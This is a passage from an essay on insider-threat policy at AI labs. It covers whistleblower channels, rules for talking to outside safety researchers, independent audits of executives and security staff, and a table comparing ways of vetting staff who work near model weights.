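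But many AI risks don't involve breaking any law, as current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind pointed out in a 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The letter also objects to broad confidentiality agreements, in an excerpt quoted in Daring Fireball's *Open Letter From AI Researchers* (2024). California's act partly fills the gap by protecting staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, but only if their job involves assessing or managing such risks. It covers only reports to government authorities or certain people inside the company, so it wouldn't protect a conversation with METR or Redwood.

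A lab most needs written rules for conversations with outside researchers. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organizations. A lab could list the approved organizations and topics, name someone to answer questions within a day, and require staff to use a channel that saves messages. The record would protect an honest researcher as well as the company. If staff fear that managers will read everything they tell an evaluator, a board committee could hold the record instead.

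The lab also needs to limit what its investigators can do. If it collects logs to catch thieves, it should not use them to find out who complained to a regulator. Someone accused of mishandling information should get written reasons and a review by a second official, as people who lose certification in the nuclear program do. The lab may have to leave out details that would reveal how its monitoring works, but it can tell the person which rule they allegedly broke.

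Clear channels for reporting concerns may also make it harder for outsiders to recruit staff. An engineer who can safely tell a regulator that the company seems to be hiding something has more reason to be suspicious when someone claiming to be a journalist asks for internal files.

### Who should monitor executives and the security team

Executives can order staff to make exceptions, and security staff may be able to delete the logs that would incriminate them. At Trenchant, the thief oversaw the inquiry into his own thefts. A lab therefore needs someone outside both groups to receive reports about either.

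A committee of directors who don't work for the company is the most natural choice. It could hire an outside auditor to keep a second copy of the access logs that nobody at the company could alter. The auditor would review every exception an executive requested and every search the security team made of its own case files. A regular audit of searches would probably have exposed Robert Hanssen. California's act includes a small version of this idea, requiring large developers to brief their officers and directors on whistleblower reports every quarter but to exclude anyone the report accuses.

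A committee is of little use for handling reports about the chief executive if the chief executive chooses its members and can remove them. A regulator or an outside evaluator would then be a better recipient. Korbak and colleagues note that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 to give independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. But evaluators mostly study models and would need explicit authority to examine how executives use their own access.

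The reviewers could also be untrustworthy. If 0.2% of reviewers are untrustworthy and a lab adds six, there is about a 1.2% chance that at least one of the six is. The lab can limit the harm by letting reviewers read the logs but not the weights.

### Comparing the positions

| Position | Insiders it is most likely to stop | Burden on innocent staff | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-grade vetting for everyone near the weights | Planted insiders already known to an intelligence agency, and people with serious problems on record | Very high: long delays, intrusive questions and the exclusion of most non-citizens | Moderate that it finds debts, drug use and arrests; weak that it finds spies |
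| A reliability program for a small certified group | People whose behavior or circumstances visibly worsen, including some under pressure from a recruiter | High for a few dozen people, low for everyone else | Moderate that it removes people unfit for the work; no direct evidence that it prevents theft or sabotage |
| Light vetting, technical limits and an open culture | Anyone acting alone who tries to copy the weights, whatever the motive; saboteurs only if reviewers understand the changes | Low to moderate: slower work and some monitoring | Strong logic for limits on copying, but few public tests; weak for culture |

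A lab can combine parts of all three. It can certify 30 people and also cap outgoing data, which limits the damage if it is wrong about one of them. Clearances for everyone are harder to combine with an open culture, because a researcher who could lose a clearance and a career over a vague suspicion has good reason to keep quiet.
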